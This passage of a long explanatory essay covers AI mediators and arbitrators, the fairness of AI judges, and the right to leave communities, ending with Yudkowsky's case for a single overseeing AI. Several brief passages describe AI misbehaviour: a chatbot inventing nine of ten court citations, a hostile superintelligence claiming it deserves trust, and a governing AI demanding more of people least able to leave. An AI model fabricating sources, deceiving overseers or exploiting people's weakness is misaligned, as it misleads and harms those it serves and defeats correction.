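The voting rule, the Schulze method, uses only the order in which people rank the statements. An earlier system combined predictions of how strongly each person would agree. That required comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and it may have rewarded people who exaggerated.

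Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the main test of an AI mediator in *Science* in 2024. They trained it with 2,110 people in the United Kingdom and studied groups of up to five, who spent about 15 minutes on each question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI wrote each statement in seconds rather than the several minutes people needed. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers found similar results in a representative sample of the British population.

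This is a modest win, since 50% would have been a tie. The human mediators were also people playing that role in an experiment, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Still, participants saw its statements as more impartial, and the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win their endorsement. A chatbot that wrote one tactful paragraph would not include such an election. Training on participants' rankings also helped a small, dated model predict their preferences better than a much larger general model of the time.

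### What a shared statement leaves open

A participant loses nothing by changing her mind about the voting age. Ana and Ben could both endorse the statement that everyone in the building deserves music and sleep and that panels would help, but they would still need to find 60 a month. Tessler and colleagues don't claim that such a statement settles a conflict. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply, and they expect a negotiation or a vote to follow. One useful output would be a list of what the group agrees on and what it doesn't. Ana and Ben's list might show that they agree about the panels and disagree only about the bill.

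The machine's election can't decide who pays for the panels. Suppose it drafts three statements: Ana pays, Ben pays, or they split the cost. Ana ranks "Ben pays" first and "Ana pays" last, and Ben does the opposite. Each statement gets one vote against each of the others, so all three tie. With only two voters, the Schulze method can rule out a statement only if both prefer another one. Adding three more residents would break the tie, but people who can't hear the drums would then decide who pays. Mediator.ai's estimates of how strongly each side feels would avoid such ties, if they were accurate.

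The Habermas Machine also depends on people writing what they really think. In the 2024 study, its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave the minority extra weight. If this also happened in a building, an outnumbered resident could gain by writing a harsh critique. Tessler and colleagues say some people might learn to manipulate the system with repeated use, and call for research on how to detect or discourage this.

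*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a deeper objection from a critic named Volpe: optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Volpe notes that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. In a dispute over money, training a mediator to win endorsement could teach it to leave out the sentence about who pays. A better test than endorsement would be whether Ana and Ben are still keeping to their agreement three months later.

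Participants in the 2024 study never spoke to one another. This may have made them more candid, since nobody was there to judge them. But Tessler and colleagues note that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which people build more easily face to face.

The machine may be better suited to helping residents write a noise rule before anyone quarrels. Tessler and colleagues list neighbourhood associations among its most practical uses and suggest a way to handle large groups. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could read the statements from every stage and check whether their views were still included. This method is still a proposal, and the researchers warn that statements for large groups might be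 bland.

### An AI that drafts and an arbitrator who signs

Arbitration is private adjudication in which the parties agree to be bound by an arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes in autumn 2025 and has since extended it to commercial disputes. It still handles only two-party cases decided on documents alone.

Both sides must opt in, and if either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the software summarises these for them to check and correct. It then writes an overview of the case, including a timeline, which the parties can comment on. A human arbitrator reviews the overview and comments, edits a list of the key issues and gives feedback on the software's analysis of them. The software drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and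 issues. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) adds that the parties may object to the choice of arbitrator, and that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator didn't understand their evidence or arguments, and checking the summaries helps with this. If Ben used such a service, he could make sure the record mentioned his early shifts. But the parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so Ben couldn't tell how much weight the software gave to his shifts or whether the arbitrator changed the draft.

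The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that come 20–25% sooner. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives the association's time estimate as a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a reduction of 40–50%. The National Law Review attributes the advertised percentages to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. No completed case had therefore confirmed the savings by then.

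Consent is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because delay often suits one side. If Ana can keep drumming until someone decides the case, she has no reason to agree to a faster procedure. A landlord could get consent in advance by putting an arbitration clause in every lease, but Ana might then agree to an AI arbitrator without noticing.

The fees would also deter neighbours. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* reports that the person bringing a claim pays $2,500 for administration and the human arbitrator. If the figures in the neighbours' table were in dollars, Ben would need almost 16 months of quiet, worth $160 a month, to recover the fee. Software can make drafting almost free, but small disputes will stay expensive as long as a person has to review each one.

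A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, produces a non-binding prediction from one party's submission, which could help Ben decide whether to bring a claim. But because each prediction would be based on only one side of the case, Ana and Ben might both be told they would win and become less willing to settle. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the association considers the AI Arbitrator unsuitable when witnesses have to testify live, as they often would in a dispute about how loud it was on Tuesday.

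### An online tribunal for apartment owners

British Columbia already has an online tribunal for disputes like Ana and Ben's. The Civil Resolution Tribunal has taken claims about "strata" property, the local term for condominiums, since July 2016, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2023). Greater Vancouver Realtors' *Resolving strata disputes* lists failure to enforce noise bylaws among the problems the tribunal handles. If Ben owned a flat there, he could complain that the strata corporation, which runs the building on the owners' behalf, wasn't enforcing the noise bylaw against Ana. The tribunal encourages people to negotiate first. If that fails, a facilitator can help them look for an agreement, and if they don't find one, a tribunal member decides the case.

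A statute created the tribunal, so unlike an arbitrator, it doesn't need both sides to agree to its authority. Like an enforcer of fixed rights, it can apply a noise bylaw without asking how much Ana values drumming.

In one case, a human decided the dispute, but one side had used AI to find court decisions to cite. Robert and Michelle Geismayr wanted the tribunal to approve changes that a previous owner had made to their flat without permission. They cited ten court decisions they had found with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI generated* reports that the tribunal member, Peter Mennie, found that nine of the ten did not exist.

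Two other Canadian tribunals have issued rules on AI. The Condominium Authority Tribunal's *CAT Practice Direction* (2024) guides people in Ontario who use AI to prepare their cases. The federal Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal promises in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that its members will not use AI to make a decision. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises the concern that people who understand AI well will gain an unfair advantage over those who don't. The Geismayrs' experience suggests that a tribunal may also need to protect people from their own AI tools.

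The Civil Resolution Tribunal surveys its users every month and reports that satisfaction remains strong. But only 36 people replied in July 2026, which is too few to show whether people who lose their cases accept the result.

### How fair does an AI judge seem?

Experiments can test reactions to losing more directly. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about John, who loses a legal decision. In one version an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, in another a court denies him bail, and in a third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether other people could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated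 the bail story with 5,086 people.

| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised perceived fairness about as much as replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered it. An algorithm that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but less fair than a human judge who offered both.

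In the algorithm's version, the hearing helped even though John spoke to a machine that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought the distinctive feature of adjudication was that people could take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own views about how a rule applies to them. An AI judge could give Ana a hearing in this sense only if her arguments could change its decision.

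Chen and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of why the human judge seemed fairer. Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained the gap better than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or the judge understood his perspective. Participants apparently doubted the algorithm's accuracy, even though the stories described both judges as highly accurate. If so, a public record of accurate decisions could make AI judges seem fairer.

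Researchers could build such a record for questions of fact, like whether a camera lens has a smudge. But when people's wishes conflict, an accuracy score would measure only how often the AI agreed with human judges or followed a rule people had already chosen.

The participants were also judging someone else's loss. *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, came closer to a real conflict of interests because the decisions affected the participants themselves. Over 60% preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, though not because they worried that a human would be biased. Yet participants viewed the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness. People might therefore vote for an AI judge and later resent its rulings, so a governing AI could not assume from early support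 that losers would accept its decisions.

### Human review can reassure people without protecting them

Having a person make the final decision greatly narrows the perceived fairness gap between human and AI judges. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, comparing human judges, algorithms and humans who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review closed the gap overall, even when the human barely looked at the case. It closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In a smaller experiment with 264 people, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that decisions by humans and AI together seemed nearly as fair as those by humans alone.

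The larger study uses the term "human-washing" for the danger that token human review could make a badly flawed system look legitimate. This is a practical concern for the AI Arbitrator, since Mondaq reports that the American Arbitration Association has published no firm guidance on how deeply the human arbitrator must review a case. Parties might trust the award equally whether the arbitrator spent a minute or a day on it. User surveys would not reveal the difference, so someone would have to examine the reviews directly.

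One check would be to give reviewers some drafts with deliberate errors and count how many errors they caught. Another would be to have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they saw the AI's drafts, then compare their decisions with the drafts. If they almost never disagreed with drafts they had seen, but often reached different results without them, the drafts would probably be determining the outcomes.

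### Reasons and consistency

People who lose also want to know why. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and university admission. One group saw no reasons, a second saw only a statement that the decision followed the regulations, and a third saw the general criteria. The last two groups saw the criteria and how they applied to the person. One of these groups was told what had caused the decision, and the other was told what would have changed it.

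Giving reasons about the individual case made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. It helped automated decisions more, and in some cases made them seem as fair as human ones. Telling Ana that "the decision follows the noise rules" would give her no reason specific to her case. "You must stop at nine because Ben gets up before dawn" would give her the cause of the ruling, and "You could play until ten if you installed panels" would give her a way to change it.

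However, the researchers wrote the explanations in this experiment as samples, rather than taking them from a working AI. A language model could also write a convincing personal explanation for either result, so Ana would need some way to test hers. If the AI judge's explanation is that Ben's early shifts were decisive, someone could run the case again with Ben working ordinary office hours. If Ana still had to stop at nine, the shifts were not the real reason.

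The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it helps courts apply the law to a case or is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Henning and Langenbach, who wrote shortly before the EU adopted the Act, point out that it gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to request an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. They add that it does not specify how to provide that explanation. An official might therefore accept a general statement of the criteria that Ana would find inadequate.

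An AI judge should also treat like cases alike, but changing the model can change the result. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test in which two versions of Claude decided the same dispute over a charge between a customer and a company called Lemon. The older version found strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer one agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled for Lemon because the customer had the burden of proof and hadn't met it. Lawyers could defend either approach, so whoever chose the version effectively decided the case.

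An authority could use one version of the model for everybody and announce any change in advance. The model still would not be perfectly consistent, since the models in Du's audit changed some of their recommendations on identical cases. A very consistent model can also repeat the same mistake in every building. Human judges vary more, but one judge's mistake usually affects only the people in that courtroom.

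### Appeal, correction and someone to answer for the decision

Ana could refuse a mediator's terms or refuse to let an AI arbitrator hear her case. A governing AI's decisions would bind her without her consent, so she would need other protections. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* calls an appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. Having the same model review the case again would be a poor substitute, because it could easily repeat its mistake. A different model might catch some errors, but models trained on similar data may miss the same ones.

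The system would also need a rule for what happens during an appeal. Suppose an AI judge orders quiet and the appeal takes three months. If Ana must stop drumming in the meantime, she loses 300 even if she eventually wins. If she may continue, Ben loses 480 even if the appeal fails. The interim rule also sets the disagreement point (what each gets without a deal) for any bargaining during the appeal. Faster appeals could reduce these losses but would require more human judges, and AI rulings would be attractive partly because they need so few.

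People should be able to start correcting the system's view of their preferences before it rules. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people what the Habermas Machine predicts about their preferences and letting them correct it. They warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, so a resident who writes awkwardly could lose influence without knowing it. In a binding dispute, though, people could use corrections to exaggerate, so the system should accept them most readily when someone else can confirm them, as Ben's employer could confirm his working hours.

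An AI system could also correct errors on a larger scale than a court. Suppose it has used the wrong figure for how much sound passes through a common type of wall. A court would normally reopen only the cases of people who appealed. The AI could search its records for every ruling that relied on that figure, tell the people affected and decide those cases again. It could do this only if it had kept the evidence, the model version and the reasons for each ruling, and if someone outside the system could order the search.

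Another question is who is responsible for a bad decision. An official of the American Arbitration Association says in Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* that the human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". Courts may have to decide how much of the work an arbitrator can delegate. Bloomberg Government describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first case about whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI's help has outsourced his role. Evans suggests that a reformed US law on awards made by AI alone should cover informed consent, explanations, bias, accountability and meaningful judicial review.

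An official's signature is a weak safeguard if the official had no time to disagree. Someone who approved a thousand drumming orders a day could be punished for a bad one but could hardly have prevented it. It would make more sense to hold that official responsible for whether the checks worked, and elected politicians responsible for the rule the AI applied. Ana could then ask a judge whether the AI had applied the noise rule to her correctly, and ask the politicians why the rule favored Ben in the evening.

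## Does it help if people can move apart?

If Ana loses her case and can't persuade anyone to change the noise rule, she can still move. Moving to another community instead of settling the dispute is a form of exit. Exit separates people whose wishes clash, and it also limits what a community can impose on anyone who could leave.

Suppose a similar flat is vacant across town, with no neighbour behind the wall. If either of them took it, Ana would have her 100 and Ben his 160, a total of 260, compared with 170 from the panels. But suppose the money and time needed to move come to 1,800, whoever moves, and both neighbours would otherwise have stayed for two more years. Spread over those two years, that is 75 a month, which leaves 185, still better than the panels. If they would have stayed for only 15 months, it is 120 a month, which leaves 140, and the panels are better.

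### Who moves, and who pays?

The law determines which neighbour has a reason to move, though it doesn't require anyone to. The table again assumes that the neighbours split any gain from a deal equally.

| Monthly cost of moving | Who holds the right | Result | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Ana | Ben moves | 100 | 85 |
| 75 | Ben | Ana moves | 25 | 160 |
| 120 | Ana | Soundproof | 115 | 55 |
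| 120 | Ben | Soundproof | 5 | 165 |

When moving costs 75, whoever lacks the right leaves and pays for the move. When it costs 120, nobody moves, but being able to move still helps Ben if Ana has the right. He could leave and keep 40, so he can hold out for better terms, and he ends with 55 instead of the 35 he got when he couldn't move. If Ben has the right, Ana can't credibly threaten to leave, because moving would cost her more than her drumming is worth.

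Letting people leave therefore reduces the value of holding the right from 130 a month to 110 or 75, depending on the cost of moving.

The next neighbour may also be noisy. Suppose every vacant flat has someone behind the wall, and one in five of those people drums. Ben can then expect 128 from a new flat instead of 160, or 53 after a moving cost of 75, so the panels are again the better choice. If he pays Ana to leave instead, a new tenant will take her flat with the same right to drum. He might have to pay again, and a landlord who noticed could start advertising to drummers. A noise rule that binds every tenant in the building would protect him for longer than a payment to one of them.

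### Do people sort themselves by what they want?

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people choose among towns much as they choose among goods, by moving to the one whose mix of taxes and services suits them. He was answering Paul Samuelson, who had pointed out that people have reason to hide how much they want a public service if others will pay for it. Moving reveals their preference. If Ben pays an extra 80 a month to live in a building that bans instruments rather than an otherwise identical one that allows them, quiet must be worth at least that much to him.

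The theory assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. It also assumes that no town's services affect other towns. In practice, people have far fewer choices. If they disagreed on ten independent yes-or-no questions, satisfying everyone would take 1,024 kinds of community. With fewer kinds available, Ana might find that the only building that allows drums doesn't allow her dog.

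People do sort themselves by preference to some extent. Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh tested Tiebout's idea in 2008 with data on air pollution in California and found that people moved towards cleaner air. But Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found in 2003 that American communities had become more alike since the nineteenth century, both in their policies and in signs of what residents wanted. Moving had become much cheaper over that time, so if people chose homes mainly for local services, communities should have grown more different.

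Work and family probably matter more. In 2011, John Kennan and James Walker estimated that moving to another state would cost a typical young white American man with only a high-school education the equivalent of about $312,000, far more than any removal firm charges. The estimate is for an average hypothetical move, and people who actually move tend to do so when it costs them much less. The share of Americans who moved home each year fell from about a fifth in the 1950s to less than a tenth by the early 2020s.

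Leaving an online community is far easier, but it doesn't free people from being governed. *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025), a law paper, argues that all online communities above a moderate size tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate what members post. A drummer who left one forum because of its rules would probably find that the next one has moderators too.

### What the threat of leaving prevents

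In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation, which he called exit, with complaining to it, which he called voice. Either can push an organisation to improve, but exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most forceful critics, and public money covered its losses. A noisy building could get worse in the same way if the residents who would campaign hardest for quiet left first.

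Voice alone may not protect anyone either. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines one of 10,000 slaves whose master gradually becomes kinder, then hands his power to a vote of the other slaves, and finally lets this slave vote too. Nozick asks at which step the slavery ended. One vote in 10,000 gives Ana little control over a rule that most of her neighbours like.

If moving would cost a resident 75 a month, her building can treat her up to 75 a month worse than another would before she leaves. Someone who is frail or has children at the local school might put up with four times as much. A governing AI could estimate these costs and demand more from the people least able to leave. If it had to apply the same rule to everyone, it couldn't do this without also driving away the residents who could easily go, so their ability to leave would protect some of the people who stay.

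### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick builds a political ideal on the right to leave. He asks you to imagine the world you would most like to live in, including its inhabitants. Each inhabitant may stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants have the same right. People keep leaving, and some worlds may eventually become stable because nobody in them can imagine another lasting world they would rather join. Nozick calls a world that anyone may leave an "association" and one that holds some people back an "east-berlin".

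In a stable association, no group of members would all be better off on their own. An association ruled by an absolute monarch who exploits everybody is unstable, because the subjects would leave for an otherwise identical world without the monarch. Ana and Ben's arrangement of sharing a wall is also unstable if moving is free. They have 260 apart and at most 170 together, so they would remain neighbours only if living near each other were worth at least another 90 a month to them.

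Real people can't invent worlds, so Nozick's practical proposal is a framework in which they are free to found, join and leave communities. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) summarises his reasons. He lists people as different as Socrates, Picasso, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could design a single ideal society. Even if one existed, he argues, trying out many communities would be the best way to find it.

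The framework is libertarian, but communities within it needn't be. A commune could abolish private property among its members, and a religious town could put worship at the centre of public life. One building could ban all instruments while another allowed drumming at midnight, and no authority would have to decide which rule was right.

*Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) describes several current movements that share this hope of choosing a community by its values instead of being born into one. Some want as much legal independence as possible so they can write laws from scratch. Others would work more gradually alongside existing institutions.

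A right to leave helps people less if they have nowhere to go. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, objects that for many people who are old, sick or poor, the minimal state would be more of a nightmare than a dream. Nozick's framework doesn't require anyone to found a community that would accept them. A town that offered generous care would attract people who needed it, and might lose the taxpayers who funded that care.

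### Islands and sectors

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) argues that separate communities could help people deal with indirect harms, such as a tobacco advertisement that leads more people to smoke, or open boxes of doughnuts at work that make it harder to diet. A liberal society lets people do as they like if they don't harm others. If the law counts indirect harms, people have grounds to control almost everything their neighbours do, but if it ignores them, nobody can create the surroundings they want. In separate communities, dieters could ban doughnuts without having to convince anyone else that doughnuts are a problem.

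In the essay, a wizard offers free ships to any group that wants to settle an uninhabited island under its own charter. A common government, UniGov, prevents war between the islands and stops pollution that harms other islands. It also keeps unwanted media off each island and gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave. UniGov charges extra tax to people who use an island's good schools and then move away to avoid the taxes that pay for them. This protects the people who stay, but it makes leaving more expensive.

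Meddlesome preferences limit how much the plan can help. Suppose, as before, that 90 of Ben's 160 came from lost sleep and the other 70 from disapproval of drummers. Moving to an island without drums would then gain him only 90, because he would still know that Ana was drumming on another island.

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a "benevolent dictator" scenario in which an AI does the common government's job. According to the summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people approve. The world has sectors for different ways of life, such as learning, art, pleasure, religion and games, and people can move between them. Each sector has local rules, while universal rules forbid things like harming others, making weapons or building a rival superintelligence. The AI enforces the rules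 through constant surveillance, and people remain under its authority wherever they move.

### Would people want this?

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports asking several hundred people online to rate the appeal of different ideal societies on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4. The highest-scoring one resembled Nozick's, with people free to do anything that didn't interfere with someone else's life. This surprised Karnofsky, because most respondents identified with the political left. A utopia that focused on government scored very badly.

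The poll is weak evidence that people want freedom above all. The winning description also included wealth, happiness and strong friendships for everyone, although a version without them still came third. The winning description also didn't define interference, which is the hard part because Ana and Ben disagree about what counts as interfering.

*Visualizing Utopia* adds that single improvements, such as an end to hunger or violent conflict, scored 4.5 or more. People seem to agree more about which evils to remove than about how to live afterwards, which supports a framework with few common rules. They disagree even about abundance. *My hobby* describes a US survey in which only 51% favoured a world where people could work on whatever they wanted, as much as they wanted, and still live well.

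### A world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes separating people completely by giving each person a simulated world, which an AI adjusts to that person's wishes alone. He divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three parts: learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that researchers will solve the first and last, and uses separate worlds to avoid the second. Ana could drum at three in the morning among neighbours who enjoy it, and Ben could sleep in silence. No one would have to compare her pleasure with his rest or ask either of them to compromise.

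Yampolskiy adds that people could undo actions they regretted, and that if an AI failed, the damage would stay inside one simulation. He considers the arrangement strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to go unmet.

He also concedes several problems. People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other simulations or the physical world that runs them. An AI would still have to manage that physical world and divide its resources. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people, even if they couldn't tell it was fake. It would also be hard to measure how well a world suited its user, and any measure could easily be abused.

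Dividing the resources could bring back much of the original problem. Ana's world, with its crowds of fans, might need far more computing power than Ben's quiet bedroom. If there wasn't enough for both, the AI would need a rule for deciding whose wishes to cut back, and Ana could gain by exaggerating how much she needed her fans.

People also want real company. Yampolskiy would let two people share a world if they could agree on its values, with a "divorce" option in case they changed their minds. Each would give up having a world that fits their own preferences perfectly. But if Ana wants to live with someone who would rather live alone, separate worlds can offer her only an imitation of him. Status raises a similar problem, because someone who wants to be the best drummer in the city wants to outplay real drummers.

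Nozick's own example of the "experience machine" suggests that the imitation wouldn't satisfy many people. The machine can give you any experience you like, but he thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the example by asking people to imagine they were already in the machine. When he told them nothing about their life outside, nearly half chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they don't want their lives to change.

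The simulated inhabitants might have interests too. Yampolskiy describes them as philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing, or as scripted video game characters. But the more convincing they became as company, the harder it would be to rule out that they felt something. He would let a user be a king or a malevolent actor in a simulated world. If the inhabitants could suffer, that world would be what Nozick calls an east-berlin, a world its inhabitants can't leave.

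Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if people forgot that they were in a simulation, but then they wouldn't know to ask for a way out. In a similar proposal, Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with doors to several worlds. People who choose to forget the room could arrange to return to it after ten years and decide again.

### People who can't leave

Some people can't use a right to leave. Ana might have an elderly father living with her who is too confused to understand what moving means. Children are the largest such group. Adults may have chosen a strict community, but their children were born there. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that Nozick's framework would allow highly illiberal communities, with the state protecting the right to leave them.

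The political theorists Chandran Kukathas and Susan Moller Okin disagreed about how much the right to leave can justify. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas would tolerate communities that reject liberal values as long as they don't force members to stay. In his view, what people would lose by leaving affects whether they choose to go, but not whether they are free to. He also distrusts governments that claim the power to reform minorities, because they may do more harm than the customs they want to change.

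Okin replied that a formal right to leave may mean little to a girl who has had hardly any schooling, marries young and has learned to imagine no life except as a wife in her community. Even if she could leave, she might lose her family and everything familiar, and Okin thought she shouldn't have to choose between these and equal treatment. Okin added that women often find it harder to leave than men do, so they also have less influence inside the group, because their complaints carry less weight when nobody expects them to go.

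Okin has the better argument about whether exit protects people, since a threat to leave changes little if the person can't carry it out. Kukathas's worry still applies to the remedy. In Alexander's archipelago, UniGov enforces strict laws on raising children and has a representative teach every child about the other islands and how to ask to leave. Parents who had moved to an island to escape outside ideas would find an official teaching those ideas to their children. An AI could teach each child privately and patiently, but someone would have to decide what it taught.

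### Borders and scarce places

Separate communities still affect each other. UniGov can act against an island whose carbon emissions threaten the others, but islands will disagree about which effects count as harm. A high-tax island might complain that its neighbour's low taxes lure away its nurses. If UniGov treats this as harm, it will be controlling its members' tax policies, but if it doesn't, the high-tax island may lose its hospital. So the islands still have the dispute over indirect harm that separating was meant to avoid.

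Some places can't be replaced by a copy. If two religions regard the same hill as holy, offering one of them an identical hill elsewhere wouldn't help. Yudkowsky considers who should keep the Earth if most of humanity moves elsewhere in the Solar System. He suggests the people who stay could fairly inherit it if their share of humanity is at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. That share is about three millionths, or roughly 18,000 of the six billion people alive when he wrote. The suggestion works if nearly everyone else is glad to go. If billions also wanted to live where they grew up, a fair share of matter elsewhere wouldn't be a substitute for them.

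### Why some authority has to stand above the communities

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for not leaving each community entirely to itself. Both begin with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many separate communities called polises. If every polis had perfect defences, the rulers of one could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. The victims couldn't leave, because the rulers would control the way out.

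The second reason is that new polises would keep appearing, and sooner or later one would be hostile. Suppose each new superintelligent AI starts its own polis and has a 1% chance of being an aggressor. The chance of at least one aggressor is 63% after 100 polises and over 99% after 500. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. A single aggressor could destroy everyone who didn't already have strong enough defences.

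Because of these dangers, he favours a single Sysop for everyone. Communities could still run their own rules on top of it, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse a conscious being. To do this, it would need to be able to see into every community, including one whose members had moved there to get away from AI. Those members might object to it however well it was hidden.

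A single system also carries a risk. If it had the same 1% chance of being hostile, people would face that risk once instead of hundreds of times, but they would have nowhere to go if it was hostile. Yudkowsky acknowledges the objections that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to depend on only one. He would leave the AI to assess these too. But people can't safely rely on its answer, because a hostile AI could also say that it deserved their trust. They would need ways to correct or replace it from inside, because they could no longer restrain it by threatening to leave.

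### Which rights would it enforce?

An authority above all the communities needs a list of what it forbids everywhere. Nozick's state would protect people, their property and their contracts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, it could tax citizens to pay for police, courts and an army, but not for health care, education or relief of poverty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that in his later work, the only ethics compulsory in every society is the "ethics of respect", which mainly requires people not to interfere with one another. Alexander's list is longer, with rules on pollution, media, taxes and the upbringing of children.

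Nozick held that two independent arguments, one from individual rights and one from the variety of human ideals, lead to the minimal state. *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* critically examines this claim. The argument from variety gives people good reason to want the freedom to found, join and leave communities, but it doesn't settle what that freedom includes. Under Nozick's rules, Ana may leave but must pay the 1,800 herself, while UniGov would give her a free ticket. Someone who can't afford to move may think only UniGov gives her a real right to leave, but the taxpayers who fund the ticket may think that making them pay for it violates their rights.

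The list also has to cover noise. If a village of drummers opened next to a village of light sleepers, the authority would have to decide how much sound could cross the boundary, and at what hours. The villagers could bargain over soundproof panels or move farther apart, but who paid would again depend on whether the drummers had a right to make noise or the sleepers had a right to quiet.

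## Do lasting conflicts defeat the idea of an ideal society?

Even if the drummers and the light sleepers live in separate villages, they can still quarrel over how much sound may cross the field between them. Conflicts like this seem to rule out an ideal society, by the following argument:

1. An ideal society satisfies everyone's legitimate preferences.
2. Some legitimate preferences conflict, so no society can satisfy them all.
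3. Therefore, no society is ideal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the ideal must reject one of them. Calling a preference legitimate only if it fits with everybody else's is a quick way to reject the second, but someone would then have to decide whether Ana's wish to drum or Ben's wish to sleep was illegitimate, which is their original dispute. A more useful definition counts a preference as legitimate if it concerns the person's own life and doesn't aim to hurt or control anyone else. By this definition, Ana's wish to drum and Ben's wish to sleep are both legitimate, but his disapproval of drummers is not.

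### Disputes that technology can end

Ana and Ben conflict only because their wall lets sound through. Suppose the panels become free but work no better than before. The joint value rises from 170 to 230, but neither neighbour gets quite the outcome they like best. Whoever holds the right can refuse the panels until the other neighbour pays for consent. If they split the gain equally, Ana ends with 165 a month if she holds the right and 35 if Ben does. The right is therefore still worth 130, as it was when the panels cost 60.

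If either neighbour could fit a free panel on their own side of the wall that blocked all the sound from passing through without dulling it in the room where it was made, Ana would get her full 100 and Ben his full 160, whoever held the right, because neither would need the other's consent. The right would be worth nothing, so they would have no reason to fight over it. Cheap technology therefore shrinks a dispute, but ends it only if it works almost perfectly and one side can use it alone. Similar inventions could end disputes over cooking smells and glaring headlights, and an authority might do more good by paying for them than by ruling on complaints.

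### Goods that growth can't multiply

Suppose the building has one top-floor flat with a view of the lake, and Ana and Ben both want it. If everyone's income doubles, each can bid twice as much, but one of them will still lose. The economist Fred Hirsch argues in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership, which he called positional goods.

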